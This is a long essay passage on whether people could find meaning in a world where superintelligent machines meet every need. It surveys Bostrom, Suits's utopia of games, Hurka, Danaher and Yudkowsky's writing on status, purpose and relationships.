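A hedonist would say this solves the problem. Pearce writes on his website, HedWeb, that pleasure is "the engine of meaning" and that prolonged suffering drains life of purpose. In his view, anything that matters to people matters because of how good or bad it feels. If he is right, a designer who can produce good feelings directly has no reason to keep struggle.

Pearce may be right that nothing would matter to a being without feelings, but it doesn't follow that feelings are all that matters. Having feelings could be what allows other things to matter to a being.

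Critics of hedonism usually reply that people also care about what is real. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. He expected most people to refuse, because they want to actually write a novel or make a friend, not just believe they have.

People's reluctance to enter Nozick's experience machine is weaker evidence against hedonism than it looks. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they had always lived in such a machine and could now leave. When he told them nothing about their real lives, nearly half chose to stay, so part of the reluctance to enter may be attachment to the life one already has. But the result doesn't help hedonists much. When De Brigard told other students that in reality they were rich artists living in Monaco, half still chose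 to stay, though people who cared only about pleasure would probably have left.

Bostrom's prediction that sceptics would change their minds can't settle the question either, because a device that made everything seem wonderful would also make itself seem wonderful. People can't know how good the device is without trying it, but once they have tried it they are no longer impartial.

Still, wireheading limits how badly a utopia can fail. If every other source of purpose disappeared, people could at least be happy, and anyone who agreed with Pearce would think they had lost nothing. Bostrom also points out that ending the present world's suffering might be reason enough to want a solved world, whatever people did there.

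For people who want bliss to be about something, Bostrom adds beauty and understanding. Machines could give a reader the judgement of a great critic, or even let her appreciate art that no present human could follow. They could deepen her understanding of science in the same way, although machines would already have made the discoveries. Hammerton describes these as lives of immense pleasure and "heartrending beauty", but people would spend them appreciating art and science rather than contributing to either.

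People who don't need to work can easily fill their time with activities such as dancing, singing or golf. Golf also gives the player a simple artificial purpose, getting the ball into the hole, and games can supply a very large number of such purposes. But someone who objects that it doesn't matter to anyone whether the ball goes in needs an answer other than more games.

### Climbing a mountain to cheer somebody up

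One suggestion is to give people goals that matter to someone else. In Alexander's example, person A pledges to be sad unless person B climbs Everest, and has a machine make him sad if willpower isn't enough. B then has to climb to save A from misery. Alexander says A would agree to this because he is also making a difference, by giving B a purpose.

Suppose that A's mood is normally 0, and that the pledge lowers it to −10 if B fails. If B reaches the summit, A's mood is still 0, so A is no better off than without the pledge. The benefit has to come from elsewhere, such as the satisfaction B gets from climbing for somebody.

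If that satisfaction is worth 4, whether or not she succeeds, the two of them gain 4 in total when she reaches the top and lose 6 when she doesn't. On average they gain only if her chance of success is above 60 percent. The pledge therefore works best with an easy mountain, which is a problem for anyone who wants B's life to be challenging. A could promise to be only slightly sad, which would make harder mountains worth trying, but then B would have less reason to climb.

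It is hard to say whether B has a real purpose. A's sadness would be as bad as any other sadness, and B can prevent it. A need can also be real even if somebody created it deliberately. For example, a child's hunger is real even when the parents had the child partly because they wanted someone to care for.

But a hungry child can't decide to stop needing food, whereas A could have a machine restore his mood at any time. If he refuses, B has to climb the mountain only because he is stubborn. If he has arranged things so that he can't cancel the pledge, he has put himself in danger for her sake, and a good friend would have begged him not to. The pledge gives B a strong reason to climb only if she cares about A, but in that case she should wish he had never made it.

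Alexander calls the idea "a little gimmicky". Bostrom's version is gentler because no one has to threaten to be miserable, though he told Clearer Thinking that his own example was a bit hokey. In his version, A cares whether B gets what she wants, and B wants A to do a certain thing himself. A then has to do it, because having a machine do it wouldn't satisfy her. B ends up with something she wants and didn't have before.

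The gentler version is a natural purpose if B's wish came first. If she adopted the wish in order to keep A busy, the purpose is artificial, and Davis in Arena Magazine calls it the "gift of purpose". Alexander suggests that playing in a World Cup would be a more natural version of the pledge. The supporters will be miserable if their team loses, but they didn't start caring in order to give the players something to do.

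### Purposes that no machine can take over

Natural purposes are fairly common even now. The podcast's host, Spencer Greenberg, gave the example of writing a speech for a friend's wedding. An AI might write a better one, but a speaker who used it wouldn't have done what the couple asked for. Bostrom makes the same point about traditions. Most people wouldn't feel they had kept a tradition going if they built robots to perform their ancestors' rituals.

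A simple test of whether a purpose still requires human effort is to imagine a machine doing the task perfectly and ask whether anything would be missing. Many purposes would pass this test on the first day of a solved world, but some of them might not last.

| Purpose | Why a machine can't do it for you | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a promise to visit a friend | You promised to come yourself | The friend would rather talk to a machine |
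| Writing a wedding speech | The couple want to hear your thoughts | Guests stop caring who writes speeches |
| Fasting on Yom Kippur | Each person has the duty | People lose the faith and the custom |
| Remembering a grandmother who asked for it | She asked her descendants | Later descendants never knew her |
| Bringing up your own child | The child's relationship is with you | Children do much better with machines |
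| Voting on your town's rules | Self-government means that people decide | People hand the decision over |

Religion seems the safest of these, but Alexander isn't sure it would survive. Much more intelligent people might find out which religion, if any, is true. If none was, they might stop practising. If one was, they might learn exactly what each act of worship achieved, which would make going to church like filing a tax return. He also asks how people could pray with no unmet needs, or atone if a machine could remove the urge to sin.

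Those questions are hardest for believers who pray to get something. Prayers of thanks would still make sense, and many Jews who don't believe in God fast on Yom Kippur because their families always have. They fast to belong to a people and stay loyal to the dead, and a discovery about God wouldn't change that.

Formal rituals wouldn't fill much time, though. Someone who attended a two-hour service every week and spent ten whole days a year on festivals would use about 264 of roughly 5,840 waking hours, or less than 5 percent. Natural purposes could occupy most of a life only if everyday dealings with other people filled the rest of that time. But those dealings may be less secure than rituals. One of Greenberg's friends still preferred talking to him about her problems, but she already preferred talking to an AI over some of her other friends.

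Bostrom expects people to discover more reasons of this kind. He compares them to stars, which are always there but invisible while the sun is up. Pain and injustice are now so urgent that they outshine subtler reasons for acting, such as honouring one's ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape. He calls these subtler reasons "quiet values" and thinks people would be right to give them more weight once the urgent problems were gone. For example, having a good day might be reason enough to arrange it well.

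The comparison behind this appealing idea assumes that there are more stars to see. Somebody on a long holiday with nothing urgent to do may discover a love of birdwatching or just get restless. If nothing bigger was left and people had to persuade themselves that small things mattered, the change would look more like lowering their standards than seeing better in the dark.

Alexander adds politics, which he says Bostrom barely touches on. People in a solved world would still have to decide whether a dying climber without a safe word may call for rescue. A superintelligence could probably predict what they would choose after discussion, but they wouldn't be governing themselves if it announced the answer. Politics would also matter to people who didn't enjoy it, because the decision would affect them.

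### What altruists would do

A nurse might accept all this and still feel that something was missing. Her friends want her company, but she became a nurse because sick people needed care. An essay in Life & Letters (2026), a University of Texas magazine, argues that this kind of service is good in itself. The essay begins with Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.*, the play that introduced the word "robot". In the play, the manager of the robot factory promises that his machines will end poverty and free everyone from labour. Alquist, an engineer who eventually becomes the last human alive, replies that there was "something good in service".

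Service may well be good in itself, but nobody should keep patients ill so that a nurse can care for them, just as Yudkowsky's researcher should not turn down a cheap cure for cancer.

In *Higher Purpose*, Yudkowsky (2009) imagines someone asking whether a superintelligence that solved every terrible problem would leave altruists without victims to help. He thinks the altruist should answer, "Good." He dislikes the usual advice that unhappy people should find a cause, because people who adopt a cause to feel better are still thinking about themselves. They also have a reason not to ask whether they are doing any good, since the answer might spoil the feeling.

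In his account, someone gets a real purpose by noticing a problem. For example, a person passes an old woman in the street, realizes that a hundred thousand people die of old age every day, and sets out to do something about it.

Yudkowsky admits that there would be some loss, since having a purpose tends to make people happier and altruism is part of what he wants to save in humanity. But he thinks that people with no victims to rescue could still care about more than themselves, including friends, family, truth, art and freedom. No solvable problem would remain so urgent that it didn't matter whether a person or a machine solved it.

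He makes the same distinction when he describes what a friendly superintelligence is for. It should solve problems when solving them at once matters more than leaving them for people to solve. It would pull a drowning child out of a river but might leave two brothers to end their own quarrel. This rule could preserve many natural purposes, such as ending that quarrel, which nobody would have created to keep the brothers busy. Someone would still have to judge which problems were urgent, and a brother who was lonely might disagree with that judgment.

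One reader realized that she enjoyed serving others and didn't need to rescue them. She would be content to sing something simple, acceptably well, and give one other person a moment's pleasure. Another pointed out that altruists could go on increasing happiness after suffering had ended, like a charity that grants wishes forever. Machines would grant wishes faster and sing better, but the singer is more likely to keep her purpose, because her listener may want to hear her in particular.

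Yudkowsky's warning about people who go looking for a purpose also applies to the mountain pledge, since A and B made it only because B wanted a purpose. One reader's good answer was that someone who chose to become an altruist for selfish reasons may still be a real altruist now. Similarly, B might start climbing because she wanted a purpose but be thinking only of A by the time she reaches the ridge.

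Yudkowsky also advises people who want to remember having saved a life, or having helped a great many people, to do it soon, because in a good future nobody will need help as badly as dozens of people one passes in the street today. He concedes that wanting such a memory isn't the purest motive for helping, but thinks it is a useful one.

### Can a life have meaning without being useful?

The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces something of value. As Hammerton explains, Bostrom accepts that lives in deep utopia would fail this test if human effort made no difference. Bostrom replies that people could still love and appreciate the good things around them, and would have more such things to appreciate than we do, and he asks why that shouldn't be enough.

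Bostrom also proposes his own theory, "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose". Roughly, a purpose gives a person's life meaning if it takes up a large part of that life and the person has a strong reason to adopt it that comes from outside their everyday existence. A nun who devotes her life to God meets these conditions if God exists. Someone devoted to a stamp collection probably doesn't meet them, however much he enjoys it. The theory doesn't require anyone to be useful, because the nun's devotion needn't produce anything.

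Hammerton thinks this shows at least one plausible theory allows for meaningful lives in utopia. But Bostrom doesn't defend that theory against its rivals, so he gives someone who agrees with Metz no reason to change their mind. Hammerton also wants to know how to weigh different goods against each other. Bostrom suggests that extreme pleasure and beauty might compensate for a shortage of meaning, but he doesn't say how much pleasure makes up for how much meaning.

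Hammerton offers a possible reply: Bostrom never meant to go deeply into the technical theory of value. That is a fair defence of the book, but it doesn't help the people he wrote it for. If a committee ever has to choose between a blissful world and a more purposeful one, it will need to know how much bliss is worth giving up for a given gain in purpose.

### Who would be living there?

Bostrom's critics also doubt that the inhabitants of a solved world would want what he wants. In *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson complains that Bostrom writes about people much like himself, whom Hanson describes as leftist academics in rich Western countries. People from other civilizations might have wanted honour, the conquest of their enemies, or vast numbers of descendants. Hanson expects future cultures to differ from ours at least as much as past ones did. He also thinks beings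 like us are unlikely to stay rich, peaceful and in control of far more capable machines.

Davis goes further and thinks that anyone who lived to see such a world would want to change, so most of its inhabitants would eventually not be human. These are good reasons to doubt Bostrom as a forecaster, but they don't show that he is wrong about what people like us should want. That matters because people like us may build the machines.

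A reader of Hanson's post observed that only about 5,000 stars are visible at night, which makes the wish for numerous descendants quite modest. If someone has three children and every descendant does the same, the eighth generation alone has 6,561 members. But if every couple had three children, each generation would be 50% larger than the last, and the eighth would be about 26 times the size of the present one, with all their ancestors still alive in a world without ageing.

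Population growth could bring wealth per person back down to ordinary levels, as the economist Thomas Malthus argued in 1798. McCluskey criticizes Bostrom for raising this problem without saying how a solved world would prevent it. McCluskey considers it a trade-off that readers can't judge, not a strong argument against utopia. The problem is worse if bringing up children is one of the few natural purposes left, because people would then have more reason to have them. A designer might have to limit one of the best sources of purpose to keep the world solved.

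McCluskey thinks Bostrom also neglected his best argument by mentioning only briefly that some Eastern traditions teach people not to be attached to having a purpose. If people can learn to live well without one, they may not need most of Bostrom's other answers. McCluskey expects that his own feelings about purpose would change a great deal over millions of years. Losing the attachment through meditation would still change the mind, but meditation is slow and people can stop, so it avoids the main danger of using a machine to remove a desire.

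*Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe* (Chapman, 2026) takes a similar view. David Chapman, who writes about meaning and once did research in AI, uses "eucatastrophe" for a sudden turn of events that averts disaster. He thinks people get into trouble when they look for meaning somewhere else, such as in another world or in the future, and then find ordinary life inadequate. If a superintelligence satisfied every desire, there might be nothing left to hope for. Chapman suspects that this could be good for people, because hope distracts them from what is in front of them. Keynes similarly criticized people who care more about the future than the present, using the example of a man who loves only his cat's kittens' kittens.

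This is good advice for someone who is always waiting for life to begin. It fits less well with projects that take years. The furniture maker enjoys cutting the joints today partly because she looks forward to finishing the chair.

Chapman also argues that people needn't fear losing the meanings they get from work, because particular meanings fade all the time and new ones replace them. He says work is meaningful only for a minority anyway. But in 2019 the economists Robert Dur and Max van Lent analysed surveys of about 100,000 workers in 47 countries and found that only 8 percent considered their jobs socially useless, with another 17 percent unsure. Many of the rest may still find little meaning in their work, since a useful job can be tedious. Most workers apparently do feel useful, though, and a solved world would take that feeling away even from people who were glad to give up the work.

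Many people enjoy the company at work more than the work itself, and Chapman suggests recreating that company in a much improved version of village life. This life would leave most of the week free, and it would suit the promises and rituals that no machine can take over, because villagers know who baked the wedding cake and who missed the funeral.

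## Making games the main activity

Village life would still leave people with free time, and golf and Bostrom's other artificial purposes could fill some of it. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits gave games a much larger role. He argued that if machines met every need, playing games would be what made life worth living.

The book is a dialogue about the grasshopper from Aesop's fable, who sings all summer, stores no food and starves in winter. Suits's Grasshopper is also starving, but defends his way of life to two disciples, Skepticus and Prudence. He argues that work makes sense only if there is something worth doing when it is finished, so he calls his idle life "the final justification of any work whatever". He admits that winter is a problem, but thinks technology may one day abolish it.

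### What counts as a game

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein had used games as his main example of something that nobody can define, because different games share only overlapping resemblances. Suits disagreed, and defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". He also gave a longer definition with four elements, all of which appear in a 200-metre race.

| Element | Suits's name for it | In a 200-metre race |
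|---|---|---|
| A goal that makes sense without the game | Prelusory goal (from *ludus*, Latin for "game") | Crossing a line before the other runners |
| The means that the rules permit | Lusory means | Running round the bend in one's own lane |
| Rules that forbid more efficient means | Constitutive rules | No cutting across the infield |
| Accepting the rules because they make the activity possible | Lusory attitude | Keeping to the lane in order to have a race |

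A runner who cut across the infield would cross the line first, but she wouldn't win, because winning requires following the rules. Suits calls her a cheat because she cares about the goal but not the rules. A trifler, who stays in her lane but jogs and waves to friends, follows the rules without caring about the goal. A spoilsport, who lies down on the track, cares about neither.

The lusory attitude distinguishes games from hardship. In his half of *Games and the Good* (2006), written with John Tasioulas, Thomas Hurka gives the example of a farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine. The farmer isn't playing a game, because he would gladly get rid of the obstacle. A golfer who plays only for money is still playing a game, because he accepts the rules in order to play golf, whatever his reason for playing.

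### The argument for a utopia of games

Kontos (1981), in *Homo Ludens*, a critical review of the book, goes through the argument in detail. It has roughly five steps:

1. Machines that respond to people's thoughts do all the necessary work, and psychology has solved all problems between people.
2. Since nothing needs doing, people do only what they value for its own sake.
3. Most of what they used to value disappears too. There is nobody to help and nothing left to discover. Art has no hopes or fears to draw on, and even love and friendship fade.
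4. Games survive, because they require effort without requiring anybody to need the result.
5. Playing games is therefore the ideal of existence.

Skepticus objects that scientists value the search for knowledge at least as much as the knowledge. He compares people in utopia to Alexander the Great, who despaired when he had no more worlds to conquer. The Grasshopper replies that people could take up their old activities again, but that these would now be games.

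He imagines a man who spends ten years travelling and lying in the sun, gets bored and decides to build houses. Machines supply a house the moment anyone wants one, so the man builds only for the satisfaction of building, as a golfer plays for the satisfaction of playing. Another bored citizen takes up science. The computers already hold every answer, but he doesn't look, like someone who does today's crossword although the paper will print the solution tomorrow. Alexander could have given the world back and started conquering it again, as chess players set up the pieces for a new game.

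Once people are striving again, they can enjoy winning and feel bitter about losing. Suits thinks this would bring back art, love and friendship, so his finished utopia is much richer than the third step suggests.

Critics have attacked every step. Kontos objects to the first because Suits removes human company along with the problems between people, and Suits's bored citizens take up solitary projects. The philosopher Andrew Holowchak argues that some things would still need doing, since even ordering dinner by telepathy is a means of getting fed. He is right, but such tasks would take up little of the day. Archer and Wildman (2019) dispute the claim that art would disappear. In *Playing with Art in Suits' Utopia*, they point out that some games involve engaging with artworks, and that people in utopia would have no reason to avoid these games.

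The fourth step is weaker than it looks, because promises, rituals and other natural purposes would survive too. Hurka (2019) rejects the conclusion in the New Statesman. He lists pleasure, understanding and love as goods alongside achievement, and sees no reason to put games above them all.

Kontos also thinks it absurd to compare conquering the world to a game of chess. A second conquest would be an anticlimax, as would a second ascent of Everest for Edmund Hillary. This is true of achievements valued for being firsts, and a solved world might run short of those. But most people who climb mountains or play the violin are doing what others have done before, and they still enjoy it.

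### The Grasshopper's last vision

Skepticus also objects that not everyone likes games and that people want a purpose. In response, the Grasshopper imagines how his utopia would end. Its citizens decide that a life of only games is hardly worth living. They turn carpentry and science back into tasks that human survival depends on, and the automated world collapses.

The Grasshopper uses the vision to explain a dream he describes early in the book. In the dream, everyone alive is playing elaborate games while believing they are going about their ordinary business. He goes round telling people the truth, and each person vanishes as soon as he convinces them. He now takes this to mean that most people can't bear to live unless they believe they are doing something useful.

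Kontos blames the collapse on how Suits set up the story. In it, technology changes everything except the people, who arrive wanting yachts and diamonds and don't know what to do after ten years of luxury. People who had never known scarcity might plausibly want other things, but that doesn't help the first generation, who would remember being needed.

Deborah Vossen, a philosopher of sport, thinks the vision leaves people to choose between delusion and oblivion. They can pretend that their games are necessary work, or they can accept that they aren't and, like the people in the dream, vanish. According to Research Outreach, she believes the definition of a game matters mainly for what it reveals about the meaning of life. She sees a way out in Suits's suggestion that utopia could have "really magnificent games", because looking for games worthy of the people there might itself save them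 from the choice.

In *Bernard Suits’ Utopia of Gameplay*, Yorke (2019) treats the utopia as an ideal that can guide the design of better games today, even if nobody could live in it. Suits wrote in 1984 that he was describing something logically inevitable, because the aim of all work is to make work unnecessary, and not something ideally desirable. This is hard to reconcile with his calling a life of games the ideal of existence.

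The vision is a guess about psychology, and Suits offers no evidence for it, but it gives designers a reason not to rely on games alone. They could hide from the carpenter that nobody needs his houses, but then he would be living in the delusion that Vossen describes. It would be better to leave him some natural purposes alongside the games.

### Can anyone describe the games?

Suits urged people to start inventing utopia's games now, before they are needed. But he never described one of these games, and Yorke argues that nobody can.

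Yorke distinguishes games by default, such as building a house nobody needs, from games by design, which people invent as games. He thinks Suits's case depends on games by design, because there would be no hurry to invent them if games by default were enough to prevent boredom. He therefore tries to work out what games by design could be like. He rules out boxing because it causes injuries, and Diplomacy, a board game of shifting alliances, because players have to lie. Tic-tac-toe is too easy to solve, and Snakes and Ladders is pure chance. Even chess would become dull to people with unlimited time to study it. This leaves only unknown games with a good mixture of skill and luck.

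Yorke also thinks a culture of plenty would be too different from ours for us to guess its tastes. Its people might find competition brutish, for example. We would be like a Neanderthal trying to entertain the modern world with a game called Throw-a-Rock. He concludes that if we can't know what the games are, we have no good reason to believe that playing them is the best possible life.

John Danaher, a lecturer in law who writes about the future of work, restates this argument on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions: a utopia has to be intelligible to give people a reason to pursue it, and Suits's utopia isn't, so it gives them none. Danaher accepts the first premise but doubts the second. He argues that good enough medicine could repair boxing injuries, and that bluffing in Diplomacy isn't lying, because nobody expects the truth there. People could enjoy a solvable game until they solve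 it, then move on to another. He had also always assumed that people in Suits's utopia would mostly do familiar things for fun, which is easy to imagine.

In *The intelligibility and adequacy of late-stage utopian games*, Rust replies that people already play the right sort of game. Suits calls a game "open" if its goal is to prolong the activity, as when two people try to keep a ping-pong rally going. Inventing new games can be an open game too, since there is always another to invent.

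Yorke is probably right that we can't describe the best games of the distant future. But the first people in a solved world could begin with carpentry and football, and invent new games when they got tired of the old ones. Someone in 1850 could reasonably have predicted that their descendants would enjoy games, even without being able to describe Tetris.

### The definition and the utopia in conflict

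Vossen raised a different problem in 2017, arguing that Suits can't consistently keep both his definition of a game and his claim that games are what make utopia intelligible. She thinks that if the claim about utopia is true, the definition must be too narrow, because it excludes the magnificent games people there would play.

Erspamer and Ridge (2021), in *Are there really games in Utopia?*, trace a similar conflict to Suits's definition of "efficient", which depends on how little of a *limited* resource someone uses to reach a goal. Suits needed this condition to explain why a man who takes the long way home isn't automatically playing a game. If the man has plenty of time, the longer route isn't less efficient. But nothing is scarce in utopia, so no means of reaching a goal is less efficient than another. Since games need rules that forbid more efficient means, nobody there could play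 one.

In *Return of the Grasshopper*, a sequel published after his death, Suits describes games as machines for producing scarcity. The world has plenty of playing cards, for example, but a card game has only 52. Erspamer and Ridge reply that this scarcity affects only winning. A player can't win by breaking the rules, so the rules don't forbid a more efficient way to win. They could forbid a more efficient way to reach the prelusory goal, such as getting a ball into a hole, but machines in utopia can achieve that goal without using up anything scarce.

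They recommend Hurka's proposal to define games by their difficulty instead of their inefficiency. A hole-in-one is hard for a human golfer even if machines could put the ball in the hole. This small change removes the contradiction, but a designer would still have to limit how easily people can acquire skill, because golf would no longer be difficult for someone who could buy a perfect swing.

### Why difficulty might be worth having

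Hurka argues that difficult activities are good in themselves. Tying a shoelace isn't normally an achievement, but building up a successful business is, and he thinks this is largely because the business is harder. He explains part of this difficulty with a simple model in which each goal a person achieves is worth one point, plus one for every other goal achieved as a means to it.

Suppose the furniture maker completes two small tasks to make a seat and two more to make a frame, and then joins the seat and frame into a chair. The four small tasks are worth one point each, the seat and frame three each, and the chair seven, for a total of 17. Seven unrelated tasks would be worth only seven points. If the chair falls apart at the last joint, she loses its seven points and keeps the other ten.

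The point values are artificial, as Hurka says, but they show why a complicated project can be worth more than a long list of chores. He also suggests giving little credit to goals that repeat one another, so Peer's 162,329 table legs would earn little. Some people object that difficulty doesn't make an evil project any better, but Hurka is willing to limit his claim to projects with good or harmless aims, which would still cover games.

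Games have a further value in his account because people who play for the love of it choose the activity for its difficulty. If difficulty is good, they love something good for the feature that makes it good.

In his half of the paper, Tasioulas argues that the main value of games is play, not achievement. His view better fits an evening of cards with friends, which can be a great success even if everybody plays badly. *Games and the Good Life* finds both views too narrow. A designer can accept both kinds of value and provide some games for mastery and others for company.

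Hurka admits that games lack one important good. A doctor who cures a patient does something difficult that also helps the patient, whereas someone who plays at medicine in a solved world only does something difficult. This is why he thinks Nelson Mandela deserves more admiration than Garry Kasparov. A world without disease would lose this good but could still be better overall. Hurka compares the loss to that of compassion for real pain, which a perfect world would also lack.

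### Danaher's retreat from usefulness

In *Automation and Utopia*, Danaher (2019) argues that work is bad for most people most of the time, and that they should welcome its automation. But he thinks automation outside work threatens human achievement, attention and independence.

He considers two responses. The first is a "cyborg utopia", in which people would merge with machines to stay relevant. According to the Dublin Review of Books, he rejects it partly because people would become too dependent on technology and would still have to work. He prefers the second, a "virtual utopia", in which people would leave practical problems to machines and spend their lives in game-like worlds.

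*In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (Danaher, 2019) gives three arguments for a life spent mainly on games. The first is that people flourish by mastering a craft, and economic pressure distorts crafts. A furniture maker who didn't need to make a profit, for example, would never have to cut corners. The second draws on the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who ranked creative action among other people above the labour of staying alive, and games leave room for invention and an audience. The third is that idle people can live more freely, because employers and markets no longer control what they do.

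The argument from craft is the most attractive, but it treats all practical demands as distortions. Late payers and mass production do get in the way of good furniture, but a customer with a bad back gives the maker a better problem than she could have invented. If machines cured every bad back, she would lose some of her best problems and need games or friends with exacting tastes to replace them.

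Danaher expects critics to call this life impoverished, since people would no longer discover truths or relieve suffering. He answers that people might have a duty to step aside if machines did those things better, just as nobody should insist on driving if self-driving cars are much safer. The skills and friendships people develop in games would also be real, even if the games were trivial. These are good reasons to think withdrawal may be right, but they don't show that it would satisfy the people who withdraw, which was Skepticus's worry.

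### Sport when the result is known

Even people who love games might lose interest if everyone knew who would win. In his *Book Review*, Scott Alexander imagines a future in which scientists completely understand weightlifting. A computer uses a person's genes and training plan to predict exactly how much they will be able to lift in a year. Only a few people have the genes to compete at the top, and they all know the perfect training plan, so one of them loses because he missed a session to go to his mother's funeral.

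Lifting would still be a game by Suits's definition, and still difficult. A woman who lifts 100 kilograms for the first time has achieved something even if a computer predicted it a year earlier. But the contest would lose its suspense, and most people would know from the start that they had no chance of winning.

Handicaps could give more people a chance. Suppose the computer predicts that one lifter will manage 200 kilograms and another 150. A 50-kilogram head start would make them equal, but if the predictions were perfect, every contest would end in a tie. Organisers could instead base the head start only on genes, so that whoever trained best for their body would win. That would open the contest to everybody, though people who missed training to attend a funeral would still be at a disadvantage.

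Alexander suggests a utopia-free zone where people get randomly selected bodies and nobody understands genetics or training. If each person kept one body, results would depend mostly on which body they got. Giving players a new body for every match would spread the luck more evenly. Over 25 matches, luck would typically affect a player's average only a fifth as much as it affects a single result. But players wouldn't have time to train a body before giving it back.

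Team sports are harder to predict. In Alexander's example, a computer gives the Red Sox a 78.6 percent chance of winning a baseball game, because it can't predict every gust of wind. Their opponents would win about one game in five, but only about one best-of-seven series in 24, so a league that wanted surprises should decide its title in a single game.

But if the computer already accounts for everyone's skill and decisions, whatever it can't predict is luck. More wind would make the result less certain, but it would also make winning less of an achievement.

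Hiding the forecast avoids this problem, because skill would still decide the result and the players wouldn't know it in advance. Fans already do something similar when they record a match and avoid hearing the score. A superintelligence could refuse to predict sport for anyone. This is much gentler than players asking a machine to give them a limp or make them forget their chess manuals, which Yorke thinks looks like self-harm.

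Secrecy wouldn't stop people from buying an advantage. Alexander points out that if athletes had robot bodies, the richest could buy the best one and win. Sports might then have to give every player the same body, as some sailing races require every boat to have the same design. Players would still differ in judgement, nerve and practice, though people might eventually be able to buy those as well.

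## Arranging status, relationships and the choice between societies

A league has only one champion, even if every athlete has the same body. Most contestants lose, and losing to the whole world may be harder to bear than losing to the neighbours. In *Dunbar's Function* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that human feelings about rank evolved in bands of about 50 people and that we now apply them to a world of billions.

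The title refers to Robin Dunbar, who plotted primates' group sizes against their brain sizes. Bigger brains went with bigger groups, and extending the line to humans gave a group size of about 150. Dunbar recalls in *Dunbar's number* that this seemed low, so he looked up hunter-gatherers, who live in families within bands, bands within communities, and communities within tribes. The communities had almost exactly 150 members.

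Yudkowsky doesn't take the figure of 150 literally. Dunbar's calculation implied that primates in a group that size would have to spend 43 percent of their time grooming one another, which suggests an upper limit rather than a comfortable size. In 2021 Patrik Lindenfors and colleagues repeated the analysis with newer methods, got ranges as wide as 4 to 520, and concluded that nobody should name a single figure. But the argument about status doesn't depend on an exact figure, because every estimate is tiny compared with a world population of eight billion.

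### The best of fifty

Suppose the world recognises 10,000 specialities, such as chess, and one person is the best at each. In a single community of eight billion, at most one person in 800,000 can be the best at anything. If everyone instead lives in a band of 50 that recognises only ten specialities, and skill at one is unrelated to skill at another, a person's chance of being the best in their band at something is 1 − (49/50)¹⁰, or about 18 percent.

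| Size of the community | Specialities it recognises | Chance of being the best at something |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 10,000 | About 1 in 800,000 |
| 150 | 10 | 6.5 percent |
| 50 | 10 | 18 percent |
| 50 | 35 | 51 percent |

The single world would need about 1.6 billion specialities to offer the same 18 percent chance. Yudkowsky doesn't think people can simply invent them. He calls a speciality natural if it would arise without a surplus of people looking for one. Newton could specialise in physics, but a physicist today has to choose a small part of it, because nobody can master the whole. Tennis played with a football would have its own champion, but it seems a bit artificial as a speciality.

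The table overstates the benefit of small bands, because talents overlap and a few people would lead in several things. Small bands also help only if people compare themselves with other members. The furniture maker might be the best of 50 and still see better chairs on a screen every evening. Yudkowsky blames the media for showing people the very rich and the very beautiful as if they lived next door, but a designer could hardly stop that without censorship. People don't always need to be shielded from such comparisons, though. The winner of a village vegetable show is usually pleased, despite knowing that somebody elsewhere has grown a bigger marrow.

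Yudkowsky supports his claim that rank matters with a survey in which, as he recalls, Harvard students preferred earning $50,000 while their peers earned $25,000 to earning $100,000 while their peers earned $200,000. In the survey, which Sara Solnick and David Hemenway published in 1998, only about half of respondents chose the lower income, and far fewer made the equivalent choice about holidays. This suggests that many people care about rank, but not everyone does, and not in every part of life. One of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that people keep migrating to rich countries, where they often rank lower. Another had known immigrants to Canada who earned more than before but were despondent for a while because they had lost status.

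Small communities are also bad for people with unusual interests. If one person in a million loves Busy Beaver numbers, there are 8,000 such people in the world, but only about one in 20,000 bands of 50 people contains one. People could solve this by belonging to several groups at once, living among 50 neighbours while corresponding with the other 7,999 enthusiasts. One reader thought people already do this, as when an unpopular schoolboy is respected in an online game.

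Yudkowsky hopes that people will eventually become clever enough to keep track of far more relationships, so that the whole world could be one real community. Spending even a minute with each of eight billion people would take about 15,000 years without sleep. A reader objected that most people in a vast society can't expect to be widely known, however good their social skills. Yudkowsky replied that influence isn't a fixed quantity. He said that people could all be respected as experts in their own fields, and that good ideas would spread faster if friends were better at recognising them. He is right about respect, but only one person can rank first, however much people's minds improve.

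### People who don't mind losing

A designer could instead create new people who are indifferent to status. This would avoid the main objection to editing minds, since no existing person would have to change. It would also help those who do care about rank. In a band of 50 where 40 people didn't mind ranking low, the other ten could take the top ten places.

The designer should be suspicious of that benefit. Creating 40 people so that 10 others can feel superior treats the 40 as objects, even if they never object. People indifferent to rank might also lose something. The wish to rank above others is close to the wish for their good opinion, which leads people to keep promises and work carefully. Someone without either wish might be content but difficult to live with.

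It would be safer to remove only the desire to outrank people and keep the desire for their respect. Some cultures may already come close to this. One reader of *Dunbar's Function* claimed that people in Japan enjoy recognition for competent work but recoil from any suggestion that they stand out. That is a broad generalization, but if it is even partly true, upbringing could remove much of the desire to outrank people, and the children could still become ambitious if they wanted.

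### Partners made to order

Most people want someone in particular to think well of them. A superintelligence could offer a much more tempting shortcut by creating for each person an artificial partner who suits them perfectly and would never be bored by their stories.

Yudkowsky argues against this in "Interpersonal Entanglement", a January 2009 essay that he condenses in *31 Laws of Fun*. Few things anyone deals with are as complicated as other people, because human brains are among the most complicated things in the world. People also deal with one another differently from how they deal with objects. Someone repairing an engine works out which part to adjust, but someone whose friend is grieving starts to feel some of the grief. If people needed one another less, their lives would be simpler, which Yudkowsky considers a step in the wrong direction.

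He accepts that the shortcut addresses a real problem. In his view, men and women on the whole don't match what the other sex generally wants. He would nudge the two closer together instead of giving everyone an instant solution. Suppose men's attentiveness has an average score of 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and women want a partner who scores at least 55. About 31 percent of men qualify. Raising the average by five points would increase that to 50 percent, and raising it by ten would increase it to 69 percent. People would still have to find each other and learn to live together, but far fewer would search without hope.

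This remedy is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's preference for changing environments before minds, since it would alter the minds of half of humanity. A designer could first see how attentive people become when they are no longer tired, ill or worried about money.

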